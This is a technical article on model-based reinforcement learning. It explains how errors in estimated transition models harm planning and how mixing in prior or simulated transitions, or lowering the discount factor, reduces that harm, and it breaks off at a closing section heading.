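# Mixing prior or simulated transitions into reinforcement learning to limit the harm from a wrong environment model

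## Planning with a transition model estimated from data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. An agent, such as a game-playing program or the software behind a treatment schedule, observes its situation, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new situation that depends partly on the action and partly on chance. Many agents learn a model of their environment from experience and use it to plan. When experience is scarce, the model contains errors, and an agent that ignores them can make worse choices than it would with a cruder method. One group of remedies combines the learned model with a second source of predictions, such as a prior guess or a simulator, and weights each by how much it can be trusted.

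### The decision problem

The usual formal description is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. A state-action pair is a state together with an action the agent can take in it. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

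A discount factor γ, normally between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of the discounted rewards that follow from it. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the effect of γ in a short corridor with a reward of 1 at one end. At γ = 0, only the square next to the goal has an action worth anything. At γ = 1, every action in every square is worth 1 because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values don't show which way to walk. At γ = 0.9, squares nearer the goal are worth more, and the agent takes the shortest path.

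Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation. In words: the value of a state under the best policy is the highest total, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. In symbols:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ], where the sum is over all next states s′.

If the states are few and T is known, this equation is routine to solve. The solver starts from any guess at the values, computes the right-hand side, puts the result back in, and repeats. With γ below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Once the values converge, the best action in each state is the one that attains the maximum.

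### From counts to a plan

In practice the agent seldom knows T and has to estimate it. For a small set of states, the obvious estimate of the probability that action a leads from state s to s′ is the number of times it did so divided by N, the number of times the agent took a in s.

T̂(s′ | s, a) = count(s, a, s′) / N

The estimate T̂ is the maximum-likelihood transition model, the one under which the observed data are most probable. Certainty equivalence means solving the Bellman equation with T̂ in place of the true model T and following the resulting policy. The agent therefore acts as it would if it were certain that the estimate was correct (Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth, 2025, *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*).

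The fraction is undefined for a pair that the agent has never tried, so the model needs a default estimate. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, made every next state equally likely for such pairs and set the reward to 0.5, the middle of its range. A method that looks purely data-driven may therefore still use a prior for untried pairs.

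Jiang and colleagues also measure the harm, using what is called the planning loss. This is the largest difference, across all states, between the value of the best possible policy and the value of the policy computed from the estimated model. Both values are for the true environment and the true discount factor. The planner's discount factor can differ from the one used in the evaluation, and some practitioners deliberately plan with a lower one.

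With plenty of data, certainty equivalence is hard to improve on. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a short proof that its data requirement is optimal for problems with a finite table of states. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues are more cautious, because the known upper and lower limits match only in parts of the parameter range, but the disagreement is small. For k state-action pairs and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of observations needed in the worst case grows as k / ((1 − γ)³ × tolerance²), times a logarithm and a constant. With 20 pairs, a tolerance of 10 and γ = 0.99, so that values can reach 100, the expression comes to 200,000. Jiang and colleagues ran their main experiments on environments with 20 pairs, using between 50 and 500 observed transitions. Typical environments need less data than the worst case, but a guarantee that requires so many observations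 does not cover an agent with a few dozen.

In some domains, data remain scarce. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point to clinical trials and online education, where patients or students are part of the environment and are hard to simulate accurately. An agent that experiments freely in these domains may hurt someone, so it often has to learn offline, from a fixed record of past decisions.

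### Learning without a model

Certainty equivalence is a model-based method that first estimates the transitions and then plans with them. Model-free methods learn values or a policy directly, without estimating transitions. The two approaches differ in how they handle the average over next states in the Bellman equation. As *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it, a model-based agent computes that average with its approximate transitions and rewards, while a model-free agent approximates it by sampling. Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, keeps one number Q(s, a) for each state-action pair. After each observed transition, it moves the number for that pair slightly toward the reward received plus γ times the highest Q in the next state.

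The model-free agent needs less memory but tends to need more data. With 10 states and 2 actions, it stores 20 numbers, while a full transition model has 200. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that model-based algorithms attain the best possible data efficiency whether the agent can query any state-action pair, must explore step by step, or has only a fixed dataset. Several standard variants of Q-learning are less efficient in some of these settings. It is still unknown whether any model-free method can match the model-based ones in every setting without giving up its memory advantage.

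Doing without a model does not remove the danger of trusting too few observations. Jiang and Xie note that certainty equivalence on a table of states is a special case of fitted-Q evaluation, a regression method that never builds an explicit transition model. If both methods fit the same small dataset as closely as they can, both inherit its sampling errors.

### A safe action and a risky one

A small example shows how those accidents lead to bad choices. An agent has two actions. "Safe" gives a reward of 4 and ends the episode. "Risky" gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 10 with true probability 0.3, and otherwise to a state worth 0. Without discounting, "risky" is worth 3, so the right choice is "safe".

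The agent knows the payoffs but not the probability, and it has seen "risky" tried twice.

| Good outcomes in two tries | How often this happens | Estimated probability | Estimated value of "risky" | Choice under certainty equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 0 | 0 | safe |
| 1 | 42% | 0.5 | 5 | risky |
| 2 | 9% | 1 | 10 | risky |

One good outcome is enough to make the agent choose wrongly, which happens 51% of the time. Each wrong choice has a planning loss of 4 − 3 = 1, so the average loss is 0.51.

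The estimator is unbiased, since the estimated value of "risky" averages exactly 3 over all possible datasets. But the agent chooses "risky" only when the estimate exceeds 4, and in those cases the estimate averages about 5.9, nearly double the true value. Maximising over actions favours actions whose values are overestimated. A model-free learner that averaged the two observed payoffs would get estimates of 0, 5 or 10 with the same frequencies, and would choose wrongly equally often.

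More data reduce errors, but not steadily. The agent errs 30% of the time after one observation, 51% after two, 22% after three and 35% after four. The error rate rises and falls because successes come in whole numbers. "Risky" looks better when the observed success rate exceeds 0.4, as it does with one success in two but not with one in three. With ties going to "safe", the error rate is 15% after ten observations and still about 5% after fifty. This problem has only one unknown number. In a larger problem, *Reinforcement Learning* warns, the planner may query the model at states where nobody has collected data and learn the wrong thing from its predictions.

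### Trusting the estimate less

Regularisation means deliberately pulling an estimate away from the best fit to the data, toward a simpler estimate or a prior belief. This introduces systematic error (bias) but makes the estimate less sensitive to which data happened to be sampled (variance).

A prior is a belief about the transition probabilities held before seeing the data. For a finite set of next states the usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a stock of imaginary observations; the size of the stock is the prior magnitude. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, write the resulting estimate as a weighted average:

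T_mixed = (1 − ε) T̂ + ε T_prior, where ε = prior magnitude / (prior magnitude + N)

The mixing weight ε is the share that goes to the prior. It shrinks by itself as real observations accumulate.

Suppose the prior in the running example is worth two observations, so that ε = 0.5, and puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.2. One success in two tries now gives a mixed estimate of 0.35, so "risky" looks worth 3.5 and the agent chooses the safe action. Only two successes still mislead it, and the error rate falls from 51% to 9%. This improvement depends on the choice of prior. A uniform prior, under which both next states are equally likely, leaves the error rate at 51%, because one success in two tries still gives an estimate of 0.5, above the 0.4 threshold. A prior of 0.9 raises the error rate to 100%, because the mixed estimate is 0.45 even after two failures, so the agent always takes the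 risky action.

A simulated transition is one whose next state is drawn from a model or simulator instead of observed in the real environment. An agent can train on both simulated and real transitions. If a fraction ε of the next states used to update a given state-action pair comes from the simulator, the average update is the same as if the next states were drawn from the mixed distribution above. Learners that don't store a transition table can therefore use mixing too. Planning with a lowered discount factor, called discount regularisation, is also related to mixing.

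Another approach, pessimism, lowers the estimated value of actions with little data behind them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method as subtracting a penalty proportional to the uncertainty at each state-action pair. Online learning commonly uses optimism instead, which inflates the values of unfamiliar actions so that the agent tries them and learns about them. An offline agent can't try them, so optimism only exposes it to error. However, a pessimistic agent also passes over good actions that have little data.

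With either a penalty of 2 on "risky" or the prior of 0.2, the agent in the example errs only after two successes. But a pessimistic penalty can only lower a value, whereas Rathnam and colleagues point out that their mixing method can also raise it. The prior of 0.9 raised the estimated value of an action that had failed twice from 0 to 4.5, which no pessimistic method would do.

### Two meanings of "model disagreement"

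How many prior or simulated transitions to mix in depends on which source is wrong. The amount of disagreement between models is an ambiguous guide, because it can refer to two quantities that call for opposite corrections.

The prior-data gap is the difference between what the prior or simulator predicts and what the data-based estimate predicts. A large gap is a reason to trust the prior less, but only if it is larger than sampling error would explain. Suppose the prior for "risky" is 0.9 and the agent has seen three successes in ten tries. If 0.9 were right, three or fewer successes would turn up less than once in 100,000 such datasets. In Rathnam and colleagues' formula for a uniform prior, the weight on the prior that minimises the expected squared error of the transition estimate falls as the squared distance between the prior and the true probabilities grows. The true probabilities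 are unknown, so the gap to the data is only a stand-in for that distance. After two observations, for example, the estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so a prior of 0.3 shows a gap of at least 0.2 even if the true probability is exactly 0.3.

Ensemble disagreement estimates uncertainty without a prior. The method trains several models on the same data, varying the random starting point or the subset of examples each one sees, and measures the spread of their predictions. The models should agree where the data determine the answer and differ elsewhere, so a large spread is a reason to trust the learned model less. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) calls this disagreement the standard signal of this kind of uncertainty for learned dynamics, but found it informative about error only near the training data.

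Agreement among ensemble members is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. In the running example, suppose each ensemble member is fitted to two draws, with replacement, from the agent's two observations. If one observation was good and the other bad, the members' estimates are spread over 0, 0.5 and 1. If both were good, every member estimates 1 and the spread is zero. The true probability is 0.3, so the ensemble that agrees is off by 0.7, while the one that disagrees is centred on 0.5 and off by only 0.2. The spread measures how much the estimate changes when the same data are resampled, so it does not reveal an error common to all the data.

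When the prior comes from an outside source, a large, well-supported gap between the prior and the data is a reason to lower ε, while wide disagreement within an ensemble fitted to the data is a reason to raise it. Confusing the two quantities would therefore move ε the wrong way. If both are large, the gap may be mostly estimation noise, and the designer can learn little about the prior from it. In many neural-network systems, however, the simulated transitions come from the learned model itself. Ensemble disagreement then casts doubt on the source of the simulated transitions, so it is a reason to use fewer of them and more real ones.

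## Theory: how transition errors become bad values and bad plans

The safe-or-risky example involved a single decision. In a longer problem, the agent relies on the same faulty model at every step of its plan, so a small error in the transition probabilities can cause large errors in the predicted values. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls this compounding of errors the basic challenge of model-based reinforcement learning.

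### From one wrong step to a wrong value

Take a fixed policy and a model that has the rewards right, all of them between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's largest one-step error, meaning the share of probability it puts on the wrong next states. If the true chances of two next states are 0.70 and 0.30 and the model has 0.75 and 0.25, δ is 0.05. Let V be the true value of a state under the policy and V̂ the value that the model predicts. Both obey the Bellman equation, without the maximum because the policy is fixed. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

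V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [T(s′) − T̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ T̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)],

where T(s′) is short for the chance of reaching s′ after the policy's action in s.

The sum on the left is the fresh error made at this step. Every value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so moving a share δ of the probability between states changes the average by at most δ/(1 − γ). The sum on the right is error inherited from later states. If D is the largest value error in any state, the inherited part is at most D, and discounting shrinks it to γD. So D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD, which rearranges to

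D ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)².

This result is known as the simulation lemma. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It appears twice because one wrong transition can lose the agent a whole future's worth of reward, and the agent runs that risk at every step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that reward errors are milder. At γ = 0.99, getting every reward wrong by 0.05 shifts a value by at most 5.

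For transitions, the same γ and δ = 0.05 give a limit of 495, although no value can exceed 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to overcounting. The recursion lets the model misplace a fresh 5% of the total probability at every step, so that after 40 steps it has misplaced 200%. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the true distribution over states and the predicted one. At least a share 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so after 40 steps the two distributions still share at least 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. Adding up the discounted losses gives a smaller limit:

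D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

| γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma, δ = 0.05 | Lobel and Parr's limit, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.095 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 495 | 83 |

The error therefore grows with the square of the horizon only while δ is small compared with 1 − γ. Beyond that point the error levels off, but by then it amounts to most of the value.

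No general proof can improve on the last column, because Lobel and Parr give an example environment that attains it. The environment has two states, each of which leads only to itself, with a reward of 1 per step in one and 0 in the other. The model wrongly gives the good state a 5% chance of moving to the bad one at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the good state's true value is 100, but its value under the model is 17. Lobel and Parr note that this error has exactly the same effect as lowering the discount factor, here to 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94.

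In most environments, model errors do less damage than in this one. Jamieson's lecture notes for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning give the lemma as an exact identity: the value error is the discounted sum of the one-step errors along the policy's paths in the model, each weighted by the true values of the next states. An error has no effect if the policy never reaches the state where it occurs, or if the model only confuses two next states of equal value. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a related case, where the model of what the agent observes is approximate. In its test world the agent gets observations only in lit regions, so no error builds up while it crosses dark ones, and the total can grow more slowly than the horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for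 Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that further progress has to come from training models differently, since a sharper analysis of the same error could improve little.

### Why planning makes it worse

So far the policy was fixed in advance. A planner picks its policy by looking at the model's predictions, and that changes the statistics.

The planner chooses the policy with the highest value in the model, so the chosen policy's value there is at least as high as that of the truly best policy. The planning loss is therefore at most the amount by which the model underestimates the best policy plus the amount by which it overestimates the chosen one. Each amount is at most D, so the loss is at most 2D. This argument treats the two errors alike, but the search favours policies that the model overestimates, as in the safe-or-risky example, and a longer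 plan has more steps over which overestimates can accumulate.

An agent faces a corridor of five rooms with four doors in each. Every door leads onward with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the far end gives a reward of 1, so any route has an expected return of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Before entering, the agent can instead take a certain reward of 0.2, which is the better choice. It has tried each door twice.

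The predicted chance of success for a route picked at random beforehand averages 0.03, which is correct. But the planner picks the door with the best record in each room, and with four doors there is a 68% chance that at least one of them worked both times. The estimated success rate averages 0.84 for the best-looking door and 0.42 for the best-looking route, which is about 13 times the true value. The agent turns down the sure 0.2 in 80% of datasets, compared with 5% if each room had only one door, also tried twice. The data are equally noisy in both cases, but having four doors gives the planner more chances to pick an overestimate.

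Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, named the problem after overfitting in supervised learning, where a flexible model fits the accidents of its training data. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, add that improving a policy changes which states it visits, so planners end up relying on the model where it has little data. A low average error on the training data is therefore weak evidence that the model is accurate in the states the improved policy visits.

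*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that even a very good model can be exploitable, meaning that it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true environment. When policies may choose actions with any probabilities, every imperfect model is exploitable, except in degenerate cases where the model ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, or where all policies have the same value in the model or in the environment. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem.

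The reversal may not matter in practice, since the pair may differ by a trivial amount and a planner may never compare the two. The paper therefore also derives a "safe horizon" within which reversals must stay below a chosen tolerance. This is the horizon at which Lobel and Parr's limit reaches the tolerance. With δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon is 5.5 steps, or a discount factor of about 0.82. Cutting δ to 0.01 extends it to 11 steps. A designer can therefore limit reversals either by making the transition estimates more accurate, which is the aim of mixing in a prior, or by planning less far ahead.

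Measurements of real planners don't cleanly isolate the selection effect. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the predicted returns of executed plans with their actual returns. Every planner's predictions were too high, by about 2.1 to 2.2 units when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.4 to 2.6 at 30 steps. The 10-step figures pool a wider set of models, so the increase may not be due to the longer horizon. The paper attributes the overestimates largely to a value estimate that was deliberately trained toward the high end of the observed returns. The planner that relied only on the model's gradients, which might be expected to exploit the model's errors, overestimated the least at 10 steps but the most at 20 and 30. A hybrid that combined it with random sampling of plans showed no more sign of exploiting the model than sampling alone.

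### A lower discount factor leaves fewer policies to choose from

Jiang and colleagues proved in 2015 that lowering the planning discount factor γp shrinks the set of policies to choose from, which should help if the trouble comes from having too many.

Fix the states, actions and rewards, and let the transition probabilities be anything at all. A policy is a candidate at γp if at least one choice of transition probabilities makes it optimal at that discount factor. No error in the transition estimates can lead the planner to a policy outside the candidate set. Their theorem has three parts:

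- At γp = 0 there is one candidate, the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties).
- Raising γp can add candidates but never removes any.
- For γp close enough to 1 there are at least A^(S−2) candidates, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, provided that some state's best reward is lower than another's. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

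The middle claim is the most important, and its proof uses self-loops. Suppose a policy is optimal for some transition probabilities T at γp = 0.5. To show that it is also a candidate at 0.9, build a new environment in which the agent stays where it is with probability 8/9 at each step and otherwise moves according to T. The agent collects the same reward at each step while it waits, and at a discount factor of 0.9 these rewards add up to 5 times the single reward on average. By the time it moves, discounting has reduced the weight of the future to 0.5 on average. The values in the new environment at 0.9 are therefore 5 times those in the original environment at 0.5. This holds for every policy, so the ranking of policies is unchanged and the same policy is optimal. For a general pair γp < γ′, the required staying probability is (1 − γp/γ′)/(1 − γp), and the multiplier is (1 − γp)/(1 − γ′).

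To prove the last claim for nearly any policy, we can construct transitions in which the policy's actions lead to the state with the highest reward, all other actions lead to a worse state, and the agent stays forever in whichever state it reaches. If γp is close enough to 1, the permanent difference in reward outweighs anything the agent could gain immediately, so the chosen policy is optimal.

The theorem doesn't specify how quickly the set grows between these extremes. If it jumped from one policy to hundreds at a single value of γp, the discount factor would be a poor way to control its size. Arumugam and colleagues drew random transition probabilities for problems with 10 states and 2 actions and counted the distinct optimal policies. The count grew gradually with γp, to about 20 at the top of the range. This is an undercount, because random draws will miss policies that are optimal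 only under unusual transition probabilities, but the gradual growth is encouraging.

### The bound on planning loss

The other theorem of Jiang and colleagues turns the count into a guarantee. It assumes known rewards between 0 and 1 and exactly n observed transitions for each state-action pair. With K candidate policies at γp, and with probability at least 1 − p over the draw of the data,

planning loss ≤ (γ − γp) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γp)] + [2 / (1 − γp)²] × √( ln(2SAK/p) / (2n) ).

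The term before the plus sign, 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γp), is the most reward that the planner could ignore because of its lower discount factor. It falls to zero as γp rises to γ.

The rest of the bound is the loss caused by a wrong model, and it rises with γp. For one policy and one state-action pair, the model in effect averages n samples of the future value, each between 0 and 1/(1 − γp). Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this average is likely to be from its mean, and the limit shrinks as 1/√n. SAK appears inside the logarithm because the guarantee has to cover all states, actions and candidate policies at once. Errors accumulate over the horizon, which contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γp), as in the simulation lemma. The factor of 2 comes from comparing two policies.

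The table gives the formula's values for 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.05. K is 1 when γp = 0 and 1,024, its largest possible value, otherwise.

| γp | Short-sightedness term | Bound with 20 samples per pair | Bound with 10,000 samples per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 103 | 98.2 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 207 | 95.2 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 11,700 | 522 |

Since all values lie between 0 and 100, no policy can lose more than 100. With 20 samples, the bound is almost uninformative at γp = 0 and completely uninformative in the other rows. It only rises with γp, so it lacks the U-shape that would favour an intermediate discount factor. With 10,000 samples, the bound is U-shaped with its lowest point near γp = 0.9, but the bound there is still 95.

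Arumugam and colleagues plotted the bound for problems of this size and also saw a U-shape only over a limited range of sample sizes. They say this range starts at 50,000 samples, which looks like a mistake, because using their own estimate of K in the formula gives about 100 samples per pair.

The bound is still a guide to the direction of the trade-off. If K is held fixed, the effective horizon that minimises the bound grows as √n, so four times the data justify planning about twice as far ahead. The bound's numerical values are unusable because it assumes that a short-sighted planner loses every reward it ignores and that the model's errors combine in the most damaging way. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, planning with an intermediate γp already helped with 20 or fewer samples per state-action pair. They also proved a version of the bound for unknown rewards, which replaces the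 number of policies with a measure of how well the candidate value functions can fit random noise. However, they showed only by simulation that this measure grows with γp.

Most of the argument also applies to methods other than discounting. Arumugam and colleagues proved that when the planner is restricted to any set of policies, the loss is at most the value given up by the restriction plus twice the largest value error within the set. One way to restrict the planner is to have it plan as if some fraction of its actions will be random, which limits how closely it can fit a plan to the model's errors.

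### When short planning costs little

The short-sightedness term allows for a loss of up to 99 from planning one step ahead, whatever the environment. This is reasonable for a long corridor with its only reward at the far end, but far too pessimistic for a shop that recommends products to a stream of unrelated customers, where today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's.

In 2016 Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, set out to measure the difference. They assumed an accurate model, so that short-sightedness is the only source of loss, and bounded that loss by properties of the environment. One of their bounds uses two quantities. The influence of actions, a, is the largest share of next-state probability that the agent can shift by switching actions, from 0 (no control) to 1. The spread of values, κ, is the gap between the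 best and worst states to be in, computed at γp. The bound is

loss ≤ aκ(γ − γp) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − a))].

At γ = 0.99 and γp = 0.9, the worst case has a = 1 and κ = 10, and the bound is 90, as in the table. If κ is only 1, because the agent soon drifts away from its starting state, the bound falls to 9. Weak control alone helps much less. With a = 0.1 and κ still at 10, the bound is 83, because small influences add up over a long horizon. Low κ probably explains much of why short planning horizons do well in randomly generated environments, where no state leads to lastingly low or high rewards.

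Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, tightened this bound and added the loss from a wrong model, which it had left out. They measure the influence of actions only in states where the short-sighted and far-sighted policies disagree. If the policies agree everywhere, short planning loses nothing, and the bound is correctly zero. In most of the random environments they sampled, their total was lower than that of Jiang and colleagues. The comparison slightly favours their bound, because their formula takes the loss that the wrong model causes at γp as an input, whereas the 2015 theorem derives a limit on that loss from the number of samples. Computing the new bound also requires the true environment, so it can guide a designer's judgement but can't be used to set γp from data.

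An agent that can't see the full state, such as a robot with noisy sensors, has to treat several states as one, and averaging over them blurs their differences. Lefebvre and Durand proved that the influence of actions, measured on what such an agent can distinguish, is never greater than in the underlying environment. The spread of values also shrinks, provided that acting on the blurred information reduces performance only slightly. When both quantities are lower, the agent gains less from looking far ahead. They concede that the result for the spread is often loose, and in their simulations the spread sometimes increased at high discount factors, where the blurred policy performed badly.

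One test of the idea used 10,000 random environments with 10 states, merged into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 distinguishable groups. As the discount factor rose, the best policy stopped changing at a lower value when there were fewer groups. With one group, γp = 0 was always enough. This last result follows from the assumption that the hidden states within a group are equally likely whatever the agent has done before. In practice, an agent that can't tell any states apart can still benefit from an action that tends to move it to a better state.

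A test on Cartpole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, avoids that simplification, though its agents learned a policy directly instead of planning with a model. With clean sensor readings, agents earned the most reward at the highest discount factor tried, 0.98. With moderate noise, some lower values did better, and with heavy noise the agents failed at every setting. Each setting had only ten trained agents, so the test supports trying a shorter horizon when sensors are poor but gives little evidence about how short it should be.

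## Theory: why a lower discount factor acts like one common prior

Lowering the planning discount factor γp reduces the number of policies that model errors can make look best. It also imposes a prior on the transitions, whether or not the designer intends one. Rathnam and colleagues proved that it gives the same policy as keeping the true discount factor and mixing the same next-state distribution, with the same weight, into the model's prediction for every state-action pair.

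Let v be any probability distribution over states. The mixed model replaces T(s′ | s, a) with (1 − ε) T(s′ | s, a) + ε v(s′), using the same v and ε for every state-action pair. By the theorem, the best policy in this mixed model at discount factor γ is also the best policy in the original model at (1 − ε)γ, which equals a given γp when ε = (γ − γp)/γ. The theorem holds for any transition model T, though in practice T is usually the estimate T̂.

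### A constant that drops out

In the mixed model, the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ(1 − ε) Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + γε Σ v(s′) V(s′),

where V(s′) is the highest Q in state s′ and both sums run over all next states. The last term contains neither s nor a, so it is a single number, c. The rest is the Bellman equation for the original transitions with a discount factor of (1 − ε)γ. The mixed problem is therefore the low-discount problem with a bonus of c added to every reward.

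The bonus can't affect the choice of policy, because the agent collects c at every step whatever it does. This adds c / (1 − (1 − ε)γ) to every Q. Subtracting that amount leaves the ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor (1 − ε)γ. That equation has only one solution, so the mixed problem and the problem with the lower discount factor rank the actions in each state identically. Although c depends on the values V, it is a fixed number once the planner has solved the mixed problem.

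In the mixed model, the agent jumps with probability ε at each step to a state drawn from v. Its action has no influence on where it lands, so nothing that happens after the jump can favour one action over another. Discounting is more commonly described as the agent leaving the game with probability ε and earning nothing more. Rathnam and colleagues write this as mixing with a matrix of zeros, and it leads to the same plan.

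In a two-state example, an agent in the poor state can stay for a reward of 1 or move to the rich state for no reward. The rich state gives a reward of 2 per step forever. The true discount factor is 0.9 and ε is one third, which corresponds to γp = 0.6.

| Planning problem | Poor state: stay once | Poor state: move | Rich state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.6, no mixing | 2.8 | 3 | 5 |
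| Discount factor 0.9, v always the poor state | 11.8 | 12 | 14 |
| Discount factor 0.9, v uniform | 14.8 | 15 | 17 |
| Discount factor 0.9, v always the rich state | 17.8 | 18 | 20 |

Each mixed row equals the top row plus a constant (9, 12 or 15), and moving beats staying by 0.2 in all of them. Without mixing, at a discount factor of 0.9, moving would lead by 0.8. Mixing reduces this lead by exactly as much as the lower discount factor does.

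Lobel and Parr's worst-case environment, where a model error had the same effect as a lower discount factor, is a special case. Their faulty model in effect mixes the bad state into the transitions of both states with a weight of 5%. The bad state is worth 0, so the constant is also 0, and the two problems have the same values as well as the same policy.

Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, first proved the theorem only for the uniform distribution. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, extended it to any common distribution, and the 2024 paper added a counterpart for model-free learning. At ε = 1, the theorem connects two definitions of a contextual bandit, a problem in which each choice affects only the immediate reward. In one,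 γ is 0, and in the other, every state and action leads to the same distribution of next states.

### Is a lower discount factor pessimistic?

The same algebra arises in robust planning, where the agent prepares for the worst model in a given set. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) covers the case where an adversary controls a share R of every transition and can send the agent to any state. The adversary always picks the state with the lowest value, regardless of the agent's current state or action. This shifts every action's value by the same amount, so the robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy at γ(1 − R). The paper treats this as a limitation of such model sets, since a designer could lower the discount factor instead.

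*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It shows that planning with a lower discount factor gives the policy with the best worst-case performance across all models that mix the estimated model with some common distribution. The paper therefore describes lowering the discount factor as a form of pessimism. It also proves a performance guarantee for agents that use no other form of pessimism, in which ε falls roughly as one over the square root of the dataset's size, so γp approaches γ as data accumulate.

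The common distribution can put all its weight on the best state instead of the worst, so "pessimism" only partly describes the effect of a lower discount factor. In the two-state example, an agent that expects a one-in-three chance of landing in the rich state at every step is very optimistic, yet it follows the same policy as one that expects to land in the poor state. Unlike the usual pessimistic penalties, a lower discount factor penalises delay and does not depend on the amount of data.

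### The size of the implied prior

The common mixture can also be written as a Bayesian estimate. For one state-action pair, let α_k be the number of a Dirichlet prior's imaginary observations that lead to state k. If the agent then observes n_k real transitions to state k, Bayes' rule gives another Dirichlet distribution, with α_k + n_k in place of α_k. Let N be the total of the real counts and M the prior magnitude. The posterior mean for state k is

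(n_k + α_k) / (N + M) = [N / (N + M)] × (n_k / N) + [M / (N + M)] × (α_k / M).

Here n_k / N is the data-based estimate and α_k / M is the prior's prediction, so the posterior mean is a mixture with ε = M / (N + M). Planning with γp corresponds to ε = (γ − γp)/γ. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for M gives the implied prior magnitude:

M = N × (γ − γp) / γp.

With γ = 0.99 and γp = 0.66, the fraction is 0.33/0.66, or one half. A pair seen 20 times gets a prior worth 10 observations, and a pair seen twice gets a prior worth 1. The next table compares this with an ordinary prior with a fixed magnitude of 5.

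| Real observations of the pair | Prior magnitude implied by γp = 0.66 | Its mixing weight | Mixing weight of a prior worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 71% |
| 20 | 10 | 33% | 20% |
| 200 | 100 | 33% | 2% |

A prior should matter most where data are scarce, and its share of the estimate should fall as data accumulate. A prior of fixed magnitude works this way, but the one implied by a lower discount factor grows in proportion to the data, so its share stays the same. Rathnam and colleagues describe the effect as stronger regularisation of the state-action pairs with more data. The prior's magnitude is larger for those pairs, but its mixing weight is the same for all pairs. The harm comes from using a weight that is too high for well-observed pairs, too low for poorly observed ones, or both.

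Raising γp as the dataset grows only partly solves this. If ε falls as one over the square root of the dataset's size, as in the guarantee by Hu and colleagues, the weight on the prior shrinks. But within any one dataset, the prior still gets the same weight for a pair seen 20 times as for a pair seen twice.

For a state-action pair the agent has never tried, the implied prior is worth zero observations, and the formula for ε becomes 0/0. The data-based estimate is also undefined, and lowering the discount factor does not supply one, whereas a prior of fixed magnitude would determine the estimate entirely (ε = 1). A planner that relies on discount regularisation therefore needs a separate default for untried pairs, such as the equal probabilities that Jiang and colleagues assigned to every next state. The formula also breaks down at γp = 0, where the agent ignores all future rewards and the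 implied prior becomes infinitely strong for every pair it has tried.

Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez pointed out in 2021 that the implied prior gets stronger with more data, but their experiments with uneven datasets did not clearly show that this caused harm. The group's comparisons published in 2023 and 2024 did find harm.

### The safe and risky actions again

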